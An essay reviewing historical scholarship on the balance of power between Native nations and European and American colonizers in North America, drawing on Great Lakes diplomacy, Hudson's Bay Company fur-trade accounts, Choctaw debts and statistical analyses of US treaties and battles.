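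This is close to White's creative misunderstanding, and Witgen accepts that Onontio had real power over his allies as long as he met a father's obligations. But he objects to interpreting everything else through the alliance. People whom the French called Ottawas or Sauteurs at a mission village might be Cree or *Gens des Terres* (inland people) farther west, where they belonged to an exchange network outside the alliance. The Jesuits' map of the "Outaouac territories" showed the land where these people lived as blank space around the missions. Nadeau (2016), in *Masters of Empire*, draws on Witgen's later book, *An Infinity of Nations*, to make the point that Europeans did not "discover" most of the Ojibwe- and Cree-speaking peoples of the northwest until the mid-eighteenth century.

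Witgen shows convincingly that France did not rule the country it claimed. That does not settle whether the people there could have made the French obey them. In White's middle ground, neither side can dictate to the other or ignore it, but many people in the far northwest could ignore the French for most of the year. They were independent largely because the French were far away, and this kind of independence can end quickly when newcomers find a way to get closer.

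### Native ground in the Arkansas valley

Kathleen DuVal makes a stronger claim in *The Native Ground* (2006). She argues that Native peoples in the Arkansas River valley, west of the lower Mississippi, set the terms of their relations with Europeans. According to Penn Press' summary, European colonialism met "neither accommodation nor resistance but incorporation". Native peoples drew Europeans into their own arrangements for land, trade, marriage, diplomacy and war, and Europeans often depended on them more than the reverse.

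Two peoples did this in very different ways, as the historian April Lee Hatfield explains in *Quapaw Diplomacy and Osage Empire*, her Commonplace review of DuVal's book. The Quapaws had moved to the Arkansas from the Ohio Valley to escape the Iroquois, and the existing inhabitants did not want them. When French explorers arrived in the 1670s, the Quapaws saw a chance to improve their position, and the French, who needed contacts, let the Quapaws bring them into their world. The Quapaws were always too few to dominate by force, so they made themselves valuable as negotiators. The Osages, who had also come from the Ohio Valley, had greater numbers and met threats from both Indians and Europeans with violence. By the late eighteenth century they had built what DuVal calls an empire, and neither France nor Spain could break it.

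The Quapaws complicate the term "native ground". They set terms for the French even though they were weak by local standards, because the French were weaker still and had nobody better to deal with. In DuVal's view, Spanish expeditions had failed in the same area in the sixteenth century because the Spaniards had no connections there and seemed unwilling to form any.

DuVal argues that the Arkansas differed from the Great Lakes because the Great Lakes peoples were refugees, whereas the Arkansas peoples had kept their sovereign identities. But the Quapaws had fled the Iroquois too, and if Bohaker is right, the Anishinaabeg around the Great Lakes had also kept their identities. DuVal's contrast therefore relies on the part of White's account that Bohaker attacks. The number of Europeans and their distance from their own colonies may explain more of the difference than the refugees' state of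 mind.

White and DuVal hardly disagree about the Arkansas itself. White wrote in 2006 that the French middle ground "did not penetrate much beyond the Mississippi", which is roughly where DuVal's native ground begins. He cited an earlier article of hers when he noted that French missions had stayed close to the Mississippi.

The Arkansas peoples kept control after Britain defeated France, after the United States defeated Britain, and even for a while after the United States bought Louisiana in 1803. None of these events brought many people into the valley. But Thomas Jefferson saw it as a place to send Indians from the East, and Cherokees became the first large group of immigrants to weaken the Quapaws and Osages. White settlers followed, insisting that they were the true "native" Americans and that the United States should recognize their claims. The Quapaws and Cherokees responded with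 sophisticated legal arguments, but these failed.

Hatfield admires the book but thinks the Atlantic coast mattered more than DuVal allows. The Iroquois who drove the Quapaws and Osages west had Dutch weapons and were hunting beaver to sell to Europeans. The Cherokees and whites who later broke the power of the Quapaws and Osages came west because the former British colonies had grown so fast. On this reading, Native peoples governed the valley, but events on the coast twice determined who lived there.

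### Who depended on whom at the straits

The most direct challenge to White is Michael McDonnell's *Masters of Empire* (2015), which covers the region White studied. It is about Michilimackinac, the straits between Lakes Huron and Michigan, where Dulhut held his trial. McDonnell set out to write a biography of Charles Langlade, the son of a French trader and an Odawa mother, who fought in many of the region's wars. He soon realized that the greatest influence on Langlade's life was his Odawa family, so he wrote about their world instead.

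In McDonnell's account, as Nadeau describes it, the Odawas were strong because of where they lived. Traders passing between Montreal and the west had to stop at the straits, where they needed food and canoes. The Odawas sold them fish and corn, built and repaired their canoes, and lived so well by commerce that they felt little need to hunt. French traders also relied on the labour of Anishinaabe women, whose families gained better access to goods when the women married traders. The French set up a post at the straits in 1683, but McDonnell writes that they were there "because the Anishinaabeg wanted them there". The Odawas mediated most disputes among the surrounding nations. Andrew Blackbird, an Odawa historian of the late nineteenth century, recorded that every nation in the area had left a peace pipe with them for this purpose.

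They also practised play-off diplomacy, using the rivalry between two stronger powers to get better terms from both. They traded with the English when French prices displeased them and hinted at an alliance with the Iroquois. The Jesuit historian Charlevoix feared that such an alliance "would suffice to oblige all the French to leave Canada". He may have exaggerated, but his fear helps explain why governors put up with so much. White's book also contains Odawa threats to leave the French, so the disagreement is over how much such threats mattered.

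McDonnell told Kalb (2015), in *Q&A with Michael A. McDonnell*, that White had mistakenly described the Great Lakes peoples as refugees who were "weak and dependent on the French from the start". "Refugees" is a fair summary of White's opening chapter, but "dependent" is not. Deloria quotes White as saying that the alliance did not last "because Algonquians had been reduced to dependency on the French". In White's account, the villages and the French needed each other. McDonnell's real disagreement is with the idea that the need was anywhere near equal.

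White has also had to deny that he was describing friendship. In his 2011 preface, he writes that "People did not come together to love one another" and adds that mediation can itself be an instrument of power. This answers the complaint that a middle ground sounds too pleasant, but it does little to answer McDonnell, who accepts that the two sides mediated and asks which of them was better able to walk away.

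In a review of *Masters of Empire*, Laxer (2017) praises McDonnell's research but suspects that he sometimes overstates how far the Anishinaabeg determined the fortunes of empires. McDonnell's account of the Seven Years' War is a good test of this criticism. In June 1752, Odawa and Ojibwe warriors attacked the Miami village of Pickawillany, in present-day Ohio, and killed its chief, Memeskia. Historians had usually said that Langlade led the raid for French officials who wanted English traders out of the Ohio Valley. McDonnell argues that the warriors went for their own reasons, mainly to restore the balance with their Native rivals, and that the raid set off the events that led to war between Britain and France.

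He may well be right about the warriors' motives. But the war removed France from the continent, and the Odawas lost the rival they had used so well against the English. If the raid really did open the war, the Odawas were powerful enough to help start it but not to prevent this loss, its worst consequence for them.

### The seizure of the fort in 1763

In June 1763, at the start of Pontiac's War, a group of Ojibwe men played a ball game outside the British fort at Michilimackinac. They followed the ball through the open gate, seized the fort and killed nearly half of its garrison of about thirty-five. The Odawas of Waganakazee, a large settlement in the area, had not joined the attack. They took the surviving soldiers from the Ojibwes, protected them and later brought them to Montreal. British troops did not return to the fort until the following year.

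Like the Ojibwe, the Odawas had reason to be angry, because for years the British had not sent enough gifts to keep up the trade at the straits. According to Nadeau, McDonnell sees the rescue of the garrison as a calculated move that showed the British their soldiers could survive at Michilimackinac only with Odawa permission. Britain then had to negotiate its return, and Parliament voted another £20,000 a year for Indian affairs. William Johnson, the British superintendent of Indian affairs, concluded that the Odawas were "not bad politicians".

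White's account of the war as a restoration of the middle ground can explain the same events. The British could not hold the fort by force. The Odawas had shown that they could remove a garrison, or let others do it, but this alone could not get them what they wanted, a steady supply of goods from an empire that behaved as a father should. If the Odawas had needed nothing from the British, it is hard to see why they saved them and escorted them several hundred miles to safety.

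Whether the Odawas needed the British as much as the British needed them depends on what alternatives the Odawas had. One was Spain, which had acquired Louisiana west of the Mississippi, where many French traders had moved to avoid British rule. The Odawas opened contacts with the Spanish to press the British for better terms. This supports McDonnell, since an empire that can lose its customers to a neighbour has to be careful with them. Yet the Odawas used the Spanish connection to restore their trade with the British rather than replace it altogether, probably because Spanish supplies were a poorer option.

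The episode also makes it hard to treat Anishinaabe power as belonging to one actor. McDonnell stresses that the Anishinaabeg described themselves as allies and one people, but at Michilimackinac the Ojibwe attacked the garrison and the Odawas saved it. The Odawas could use the rescue to bargain partly because the Ojibwe had made the danger real. Not every Odawa was at the straits or as successful, since Pontiac was also an Odawa and failed to take Detroit. Parliament's money was for relations with many nations after a region-wide war, so it is a poor measure of what the rescue alone achieved.

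McDonnell seems right about the fort and White about the wider relationship. The Odawas decided who could stay at the straits, which the British had never conquered and had occupied only after the French surrender. But the British had goods that the Odawas wanted, and armies elsewhere that the Odawas could not defeat. Historians who study only the straits will therefore tend to find Native dominance rather than the balance of power they would be more likely to find across the whole region.

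### Reversal or decay

If White is right, two fairly equal parties built the Great Lakes alliance, and their relationship then decayed. If DuVal and McDonnell are right about their regions, the change there is better described as a reversal, in which the stronger side became the weaker one. The outcome is similar in both accounts, but a person trying to foresee it would have needed to watch different things in each case.

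In the Arkansas valley, the warning signs were hundreds of miles to the east. Someone who expected the relationship itself to decay would have learned little by watching whether gifts still arrived and whether the two sides still settled killings. The Quapaws could have been on excellent terms with every Frenchman and Spaniard they knew, and they would still have faced the Cherokees and then the American settlers. Hatfield rightly draws from DuVal's book the lesson that nobody in the seventeenth or eighteenth century knew how things would turn out, but some of the causes were visible. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin estimated that the population of the British colonies was doubling at least every twenty-five years. He could not have predicted the Louisiana Purchase, but anyone who took his estimate seriously had reason to doubt that the balance of numbers in the interior would last.

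A reversal also changes what the early period can reveal about intentions. If a French officer smoked the calumet because he would otherwise have gone hungry, his conduct is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army behind him. The conduct of the stronger side is more informative, because that side had some freedom to choose. On the native ground, the Quapaws chose to take the French in, and the Osages chose to use violence to keep rivals in their place. The Americans of the nineteenth century had that freedom too, and their choices are better evidence of how a strong newcomer behaves than the politeness of weak French traders a hundred years earlier.

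The two explanations can overlap. Amherst cut the gifts and his successors restored them in line with British beliefs about power, as one would expect in a reversal. But the alliance had already begun to decay before the French surrender.

In *Indigenous Continent* (2022), Pekka Hämäläinen extends the case for Native power to most of North America. He argues that Native nations controlled much of the continent for centuries after Columbus, even where European maps showed colonial possessions, and the Comanches and Lakotas are among his main examples. If he is right, colonial powers became dominant late, and for most of the period anyone forecasting from current strength would have wrongly expected Native nations to stay in control.

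This argument calls for caution. Much of the land under Native control was land that Europeans had not yet tried to settle, so its extent overstates how well Native nations would have done in a contest for it. Counting territory and victories can also hide losses inside Native-controlled regions, where epidemics and slave raids did great harm to nations that no European army had beaten. And the word "empire", which DuVal uses for the Osages and Hämäläinen for the Comanches, may suggest that Native peoples matter to history to the extent that they resembled European powers. These objections don't support the older story that Europeans dominated from the moment they landed, but they do mean that control of territory in 1750 is often poor evidence of the ability to keep it in 1850.

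DuVal insists that her story does not end with domination by the United States, and the Odawas of northern Michigan lend her some support. When the British were no longer a useful counterweight, the Odawas petitioned for American citizenship and bought legal title to land. In 1855 they won the right to settle permanently in the state, and in 1994 the federal government recognized them. McDonnell told Kalb that they had used their leverage to avoid removal. It may also have helped that they lived north of the main line of American settlement, where fewer farmers wanted their land. They also lost a great deal. *Racializing Indigenous Society*, a dissertation on the Mackinac region, describes how the United States seized more and more Indigenous land there during the nineteenth century and classed the Anishinaabeg and their children of mixed ancestry as racial outsiders. The Odawas' earlier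 strength did not keep them from coming under American rule, but the property and connections they had gained from it probably helped them stay where they were.

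## What trade records show about dependence

Council speeches and officials' letters are poor evidence of whether the Odawas needed the French more than the French needed them, because speakers and officials often exaggerated to get better terms. Account books have gaps, but the clerks who kept them had less room to exaggerate, because they were counting goods for employers who checked the totals.

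The fullest records, from farther north, are those of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670 that bought furs at posts on the shore of Hudson Bay. Its London directors demanded detailed accounts, partly to stop their own managers from cheating them. The economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis studied these records for decades and collected their results in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010). Much of their evidence is from York Factory, the largest post, where Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwe traders brought furs from nearly a million square kilometres. Carlos and Lewis (2001) point out in *Agents of their Own Desires* that neither side there could coerce the other. A post had twenty or thirty men and relied on one supply ship a year. Hill (2010) notes in *Review of Commerce by a Frozen Sea* that Native people could easily have overrun a post, but they would have gained a single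 storehouse of goods and lost all future trade.

### Measuring the price of furs

The company kept its books in a unit called the made beaver, which was the price of one prime beaver skin. Its price list, the Official Standard, valued every other fur and every trade good in the same unit. At York Factory, a marten skin counted as a third of a made beaver, a gallon of brandy cost four made beaver, and a blanket cost seven, or twenty-one marten skins.

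The list seldom changed, so we can learn little about bargaining from it alone. But the managers usually charged more than the list price, and they recorded the extra furs as the "overplus". They also recorded the value of the presents they gave in the ceremonies before trading began. Carlos and Lewis use these entries to work out what Native traders received for their furs. In 1730, York Factory sold goods with a list value of 31,834 made beaver and gave away another 1,900, a total of 33,734. It took in furs with a list value of 47,656. Dividing 33,734 by 47,656 gives a price index of 70.8, where 100 would mean that furs and goods were exchanged at list prices.

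This method treats a present as part of the price. That seems reasonable at York Factory, where Native traders apparently counted the brandy they received as gifts together with the brandy they bought. It would work less well in the Great Lakes, where a gift could also settle a killing or renew an alliance.

The company also had to pay for ships, wages and customs duties, so an index below 100 does not mean that it was cheating. In a review of the book, *Demythologizing the fur trade* (2011), the archaeologist Robert McGhee reports that trappers in 1742 received 15 to 20 per cent of the London price of a beaver skin. Carlos and Lewis think this share was fair given the company's costs, but in 2001 they acknowledged that nobody had estimated the total cost of running the trade. Changes in the index are therefore better evidence of bargaining power than its level is.

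### Prices with and without French competition

At Fort Albany, a post farther south, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region. At York Factory, the index was about 70 from 1724 until 1738, when La Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied York's furs. It then rose to 115 by the early 1750s, so the same furs bought over 60 per cent more goods. *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) reports that prices were more stable at Churchill, where the company had no French competition.

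In their survey of the trade, Carlos and Lewis attribute the higher prices at the posts to both French competition and growing European demand. A beaver skin sold in London for about 5 shillings between 1713 and 1722 and for over 12 shillings between 1746 and 1763. But the timing suggests that competition mattered a great deal. London prices had already reached 8 to 10 shillings between 1728 and 1730, when both posts were still paying about 70. The company seems to have kept most of this gain until the hunters had somewhere else to sell.

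Before the French arrived, Native traders got better goods rather than better prices. In 1730 Thomas Macklish, the chief manager at York Factory, warned London that a hatchet with any crack would shatter in the winter cold, and that Native traders would not take one unless they had to. In 1739 his colleague James Isham sent home a list of complaints about nineteen kinds of goods, including blankets that were too short and rings too wide for most women's fingers. The company also accommodated Native traders by having boys from a London charity school learn Cree, which became the language of the trade. It reserved its Brazilian tobacco for Native customers and let its employees buy only what was too damaged for that trade.

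After the French arrived, the company paid more for furs, but its directors became less patient. In 1749 they blamed burst guns mainly on hunters who had let snow block the muzzles, and in 1762 they complained of "the fickle disposition of the Indians". Carlos and Lewis explain that, with furs costing more, the company could no longer afford to let unpopular goods pile up in its storehouses. Native traders were getting much better terms in the 1740s than before, but a historian who had only the letters might conclude that they were losing influence.

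### What Native traders bought

The accounts also record what Native traders bought with their furs. Early in the century, the traders spent most of their income on what Carlos and Lewis call producer goods, mainly guns and ammunition but also knives, ice chisels and twine. By 1770, the share had fallen to about a third, according to eCampusOntario's *Economics of Fur Trade*, a textbook chapter that draws on the book.

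| Share of spending at York Factory | Early 18th century | 1740 | 1770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer goods | over 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Household goods, such as kettles and blankets | about 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Tobacco and alcohol | about 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Cloth, beads and other luxuries | about 15% | 23% | 27% |
| Source | McGhee | Carlos and Lewis | eCampusOntario |

*Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) uses a model of consumer behaviour and finds that Native traders responded to higher fur prices by putting more effort into the fur trade and buying more European goods. The historian Theodore Binnema, in his review *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2012), considers their evidence compelling. Some contemporaries had claimed that Native people wanted a fixed quantity of goods and would trap less if fur prices rose. McGhee notes that much of the evidence for this claim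 comes from a 1749 parliamentary inquiry into the company's monopoly, and that the claim was a convenient argument for keeping competitors out.

Carlos and Lewis conclude that Native groups around the Bay were not dependent on European goods or technology. Native traders refused hatchets and beads they disliked. They bought no food from the posts but supplied them with fish and fowl. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering and other traditional work took up at least 75 to 80 per cent of Native labour.

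This is good evidence that people could turn down a particular purchase, but weaker evidence that they could have done without the trade altogether. A family might spend little on gunpowder and still go hungry without it, since people used guns mostly to hunt game. Carlos and Lewis themselves think that kettles and blankets probably became necessities for the people who adopted them. The best test would be a year when the goods did not come, but their study of purchases starts in 1716 because they consider the preceding war years unrepresentative of ordinary demand. That is sensible in a study of consumers, but it leaves out the years when war was most likely to interrupt supplies.

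### How a better price depleted the beaver

Commonplace, reviewing the book, notes that Native consumers had considerable leverage as long as they had beaver pelts to trade. The company's posts took in 2.75 million pelts between 1700 and 1763. Nobody counted the living animals, so Carlos and Lewis estimate their numbers with a standard equation from the study of wildlife:

yearly growth = aX − bX²

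Here X is the number of beaver, a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and b measures how much crowding slows that growth. Growth is zero when there are no beaver and when the land is full, at a/b animals. It is greatest halfway between, at a/2b. If hunters take exactly the growth at that point, they can take the same number every year. This largest repeatable harvest is called the maximum sustained yield.

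Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region can hold 100,000 beaver and that a is 0.3. Without hunting, a population of 50,000 would then grow by 7,500 a year. If a better price leads hunters to take 10,000 a year, the population shrinks by 2,500 in the first year, and the smaller population has fewer young. By the time 25,000 are left, they would add only 5,625 a year without hunting. Even if the hunters went back to taking 7,500, the decline would continue.

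To simulate beaver populations, Carlos and Lewis took growth rates and densities mainly from modern ecological studies and field reports from Ontario, and subtracted the estimated harvest each year. The simulated populations stayed near the level of maximum sustained yield until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level. They associate a price index of about 70 with a sustainable harvest and higher prices with overhunting.

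The number of skins reaching the posts fits this account. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver skins a year from 1740 to 1743, shortly after the French moved in, but only 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s. Fort Albany averaged nearly 23,000 in two very good years, 1748 and 1749, then took in fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and 3,600 in 1770. At Churchill, which had no French competition, Carlos and Lewis found a declining beaver stock but no overhunting.

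The hunters could have accepted the higher price and limited their catch. Carlos and Lewis think they did not because no family could be sure of keeping the beaver it spared. Outsiders were not supposed to trap on another group's land for trade, but anyone hungry could kill game there, including beaver. Hosts also had to feed their visitors. In a country where hunting often failed, these rules kept people alive, but they gave each hunter less reason to leave animals for later. The Cree of northern Quebec faced the same problem in the 1930s, when beaver had almost disappeared. According to eCampusOntario, the company, Cree leaders and the Canadian and Quebec governments set up reserves where only particular Cree bands could trap, under a quota, and beaver numbers recovered quickly. The recovery supports Carlos and Lewis's explanation, though fur prices were also low in those years.

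French competition therefore strengthened the hunters' position but depleted the animals that position depended on. Hill notes that the company discouraged overtrapping where it had a monopoly, and could do so partly because it paid less there. At York Factory, the better price does not seem to have made up for the fall in the number of skins. At an index of 70, the 35,000 skins of a typical year in the 1720s would have bought goods with a list value of 24,500 made beaver, if all the skins were prime. At the peak index of 115, the 18,000 skins of a typical year in the 1750s would have bought 20,700. This comparison is rough because hunters also sold other furs and took some of their beaver to the French.

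Sales to the French also make the stock estimates uncertain. Scott Stephen, a historian with Parks Canada, objects in his review *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2012) that Carlos and Lewis assume a predictable relation between the skins traded to the company and the animals hunters killed. He adds that their conclusions about work and spending depend on a series of estimates, including the French share of the trade, the size of the beaver population and the time needed to trap an animal. An error in one of these could affect the others. Carlos and Lewis admit in their survey that changes in the animal stock are speculative. The price index doesn't depend on any of these estimates, so it is much more reliable than the simulated population.

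Binnema points out a different mistake, the claim that beaver have no significant predators apart from people. This probably does not weaken the case for overhunting, since any beaver killed by wolves would have left fewer for hunters. He thinks the finding of overhunting agrees with other recent research. Stephen also complains that the book treats people as an aggregate, with little distinction by gender or ethnicity. This seriously limits a study of dependence, because an average can hide a family that had a bad winter and could not manage without the post.

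### Liquor, deerskins and debt among the Choctaws

The Choctaws, who farmed and hunted in what is now Mississippi, sold animal skins to rival Europeans. White (1983) argues in *The Roots of Dependency* that this trade ruined them. While France and Britain both wanted them as allies, the Choctaws could play one against the other to get goods. They lost this leverage when France withdrew after the Seven Years' War. Traders brought in more liquor, hunters killed more deer to pay for it, and the deer ran short. According to *Book Review* (2007), a blogger's summary of White's argument, the Choctaws then fought their neighbours for new hunting grounds.

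White believes that by the 1770s the Choctaws depended on Europeans and Americans for adequate food and clothing. *Untangling the Roots of Dependency* (Van Hoak 1999) quotes him as writing that exchanges were "literally dictated by whites" and that resistance only slowed the damage. White calls the market the critical factor in the Choctaws' fate, but he also gives politics, culture and the environment a part in it, and he does not think dependence was inevitable.

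Van Hoak thinks that White exaggerates. The Choctaws adapted and kept some economic independence before and after the United States removed most of them to the West in the 1830s. They also tried to restrict the liquor trade. Most importantly, Van Hoak argues that White mistook a custom of Choctaw diplomacy, in which speakers belittled themselves, for evidence of real need. A chief who told a governor that his people were poor and naked might have been politely asking for presents. White later described similar appeals to the generosity of a French "father" in the Great Lakes. Trade accounts like those from York Factory would help settle how poor the Choctaws were, since they would show what people were buying at the time they made these appeals.

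The Hudson Bay figures on liquor are little help in judging White's account. York Factory supplied 494 gallons of brandy and other spirits in 1740. Carlos and Lewis calculate that this would have given each Native adult in the region no more than ten two-ounce drinks a year. In the South, several Choctaw chiefs complained in 1772 that rum "pours in upon our nation like a great Sea". Carlos and Lewis quote this complaint and say that the two regions are hard to compare without fuller trade data.

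Debt is better documented. Deerskin traders commonly advanced guns, cloth and ammunition before a hunt and expected skins afterwards. If deer were scarce, a hunter could work all season and still owe money. A hunter who owed nothing could refuse a bad price and stay at home, but one in debt might need his creditor to supply powder for the next season. Payment at Hudson's Bay Company posts could also tie people to one buyer. According to eCampusOntario, the company paid its suppliers in credit they could spend only at the post, and did not pay cash until the late nineteenth century. Unlike the many Choctaws who owed skins they did not have, a hunter with unspent credit was owed goods.

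By the end of the eighteenth century, the trading house of Panton, Leslie & Company claimed that the Choctaws owed it $46,000. According to the American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the firm had largely managed relations with the Choctaws for Spain, which gave up its claim to their country in 1798. The firm then asked the United States to let Native nations pay their debts in land. The government refused to let them cede land to a private company, but was willing to buy the land itself and let the money go to the traders. In the *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805*, the United States agreed to pay $50,500 for about four million acres. Of this, $48,000 was for the chiefs to pay the nation's debts to merchants and traders and to cover claims for depredations. A *Treaty with the Chickasaws* from the same year provided $20,000 for the nation's use and its debts to traders.

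These treaties confirm that a government could use trade debts to help take a nation's land, which is a large part of White's case. They don't show that the Choctaws were destitute, and the $46,000 was the creditor's own figure. A trader who lends a large sum presumably expects repayment, so the debt may also reflect how productive the deerskin trade had once been. The debt became a claim on land only after the United States, which wanted the land, no longer had Spain as a rival in Choctaw country.

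### When the buyer no longer needs the seller

Although their conclusions differ, White agrees with Carlos and Lewis that Native sellers in both regions did better when two European powers wanted their goods, and that they overhunted the animals they sold. The main disagreement is over whether the trade was a good bargain. At York Factory it probably was, for most people who traveled there to trade. They could refuse the goods, and they came back with more furs when the terms improved. White is more persuasive about what could follow such a bargain, even if he overstates how helpless the Choctaws had become by the 1770s.

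A seller can gain from every sale and still run out of things to sell. eCampusOntario quotes Carlos and Lewis as saying that Native people near the Bay may have lived in a "golden age" for the first seven decades of the eighteenth century, but that it was short-lived because the fur trade could not support long-term growth. Demand could also fall for reasons the hunters could not control, however well they bargained at York Factory. Beaver skins were valuable mainly because Europeans wore felt hats, and in the nineteenth century silk replaced beaver in fashionable hats.

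The disappearance of rival buyers had different effects in different regions. In the north, merchants in Montreal took over the French trade after 1763 and kept competing with the company until their main partnership merged with it in 1821. The hunters then faced a single large buyer again until the late 1840s. They still had most of their land, because few settlers wanted to farm the subarctic. The company, which had the right to govern much of the region under its 1670 charter, also needed people to keep living and trapping there. Commonplace plausibly suggests that the Bay may have been an exception among fur-trading regions for reasons like these.

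McGhee contrasts the northern fur trade with the American Southeast, where he thinks Native people had little that Europeans valued and settlers pushed them aside. The Choctaws are a counterexample. For much of the eighteenth century, Europeans dealt with them because traders wanted their deerskins and two empires wanted their warriors. By 1805 the United States wanted their land more than their deerskins or warriors, and the debts they had built up in the deerskin trade helped it get four million acres.

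## Treaties, battles and land cessions in the United States

The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, including the Choctaw treaty of 1805, according to *1871*, American Indian magazine's history of how treaty-making ended. Comparing these treaties might show when terms in general began to worsen, and whether they did so before or after the fighting worsened. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have set the number of treaties against the number of battles, compared the treaties' wording, and matched the land they transferred with census figures.

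### When to buy land and when to fight for it

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) borrowed a model that economists use to explain why people with a legal dispute so often settle before trial. According to Truth on the Market's summary of the paper, settlers and Native nations who claimed the same land first had to decide whether to press their claims or drop them. Early on, Native nations often seemed willing to drop theirs. If both sides pressed their claims, they could bargain or fight.

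Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, sets out the model more fully in order to apply it to wars between Native nations. Each side compares what it expects to spend on fighting, what it expects to spend on bargaining, and how much land a war would win or lose for it. In symbols, the comparison for the two sides together comes to:

gain from bargaining = F − N + L − G

F is what fighting would cost both sides, and N is what bargaining would cost them. L is how much the Native nation values the land it would lose in a war, and G is how much the settlers value that land. If the total is positive, some treaty would leave both sides better off than a war. If it is negative, Benson expects them to fight, or one side to attack and the other to retreat.

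Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tract is worth $100 to each side, so L and G cancel out. Each side has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $30, and bargaining would cost each side $5. Fighting is worth $20 to each side on average. The settlers would rather buy than fight at any price below $75, and the nation would rather sell than fight at any price above $25.

Now suppose that the settlers grow stronger, so that they would win four times out of five at a cost of only $10. They would still rather buy than fight, but only if the price is below $25. The nation would do better to give the land away than to fight for it. The total gain from bargaining has fallen from $50 to $30 but is still positive, so the model predicts a treaty at a low price and no war. A shift in power can therefore make the terms much worse for the nation long before it leads to fighting.

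Benson takes the principle from the economist John Umbeck, who argued that an agreement has to give each party as much as it could expect to get by force. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a version of this idea on treaties between the United States and Native nations, and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for land. Wood wrote this thesis at Montana State University, where Anderson taught, so it is not a fully independent check on the model.

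Anderson and McChesney explain the later shift from bargaining to war by looking at who paid for the fighting. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson complained that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times the value of the land in taxes. Settlers who had to fight for themselves or rely on a local militia bore much of the cost and danger. A large regular army moved that burden to taxpayers elsewhere, and it employed officers whose careers benefited from war. Fighting could then look cheap to the people who wanted it, even when it cost the country more than buying the land would have.

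### Counting treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney tested their explanation by counting treaties and battles. According to the journalist John Tierney's summary of the results, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped. Truth on the Market puts the end of the mostly peaceful phase a little earlier, at about 1830.

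Accounts of their work also disagree about when the army began to matter. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against federal policy on the Plains, dates it to the end of the Civil War in 1865. Anderson used both dates in a 1995 book. According to Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's Sovereign Nations or Reservations (1995)*, he estimated with a regression that the Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25. The country had federal troops before either war. Anthony Wayne commanded an army in Ohio in 1794, and federal soldiers fought the Seminoles in Florida from 1835 to 1842. Anderson's account is better understood as describing an expansion of the army in two steps, the second much larger than the first.

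His estimates also help explain how battles came to outnumber treaties. An extra 11 battles a year would add about 110 in a decade, while the Senate ratified 59 treaties in the 1860s, which *American Indian* describes as the high point of treaty-making. Battles therefore overtook treaties because fighting increased, even though the government was also negotiating more before 1871. Some treaties ended wars, as the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 ended Red Cloud's War with the Lakotas, Cheyennes and Arapahos. This does not fit well with a model in which the two sides either raid or trade, because they often did one and then the other.

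The date at which battles overtook treaties also depends on which battles are counted. In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) use a list of 160 major battles that Charles Paulin published in 1932, of which they could map only 101. In *Military-Indian Conflict*, Wooster gives a figure of more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes for the US Army alone. Treaties outnumber battles over the whole period if one uses Paulin's list, but battles outnumber treaties by about four to one if one uses Wooster's figure.

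Missing records are a more serious problem because the gaps may differ from decade to decade. Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war*, notes that many smaller skirmishes were never recorded. Wooster adds that fights between Native people and civilian volunteers or state units caused thousands of further casualties. Counts that rely on army records will miss much of this violence. They will probably miss the most in years when settlers and militias did most of the fighting, which makes those years look more peaceful than they were. Militiamen carried out the massacre at Gnadenhutten, for example.

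The evidence that battles increased is stronger than the evidence that the army caused the increase. A regression that looks for jumps after two wars can't separate the effects of those wars from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. In 1848 the United States took over Mexico's claims to a vast territory where many Native nations lived, and the California gold rush began. After 1865 railways carried settlers onto the Great Plains. In a related criticism, the Independent Institute's review of Anderson's book argues that his account of poverty on reservations stresses institutions so much that it neglects the outright taking of property. Officers and contractors surely had reasons to want wars, but far more settlers than before were also entering land that other people owned.

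### How the wording of treaties hardened

A treaty made without a battle can still be harsh. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitized almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, including some that the government never ratified. He wanted to know how terms changed, and whether Native nations got worse ones after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with them.

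He used a computer to measure how similar the documents were and then to find the main way in which they differed. The method, principal components analysis, is easier to picture with only two words. A researcher could count "friendship" and "relinquish" in each treaty and plot the results on a graph. If treaties that use one word a lot tend to use the other very little, the points will lie close to a sloping line, and each treaty's position along the line can serve as its score. With many words or phrases, the graph can't be drawn, but the calculation follows the same principle.

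The computer analysis does not show which end of the line is harsh, so Spirling worked this out from treaties that historians already regarded as typical and from the words common at each end. Words such as "friendship" and "peace" indicated conciliatory terms, while "relinquish" and "reservation" indicated harsh ones. He found that a single line described the documents well, and that a treaty's position on it corresponded to how much land and other resources the nations had to give up.

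In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, a summary of his article, Spirling reports little evidence that the reform of 1871, after which officials no longer called the documents treaties, changed their terms in practice. The important change came in the 1820s, when treaties began to take more from the nations that signed them. He attributes this to the growing economic and military power of the United States. The trend continued after 1871.

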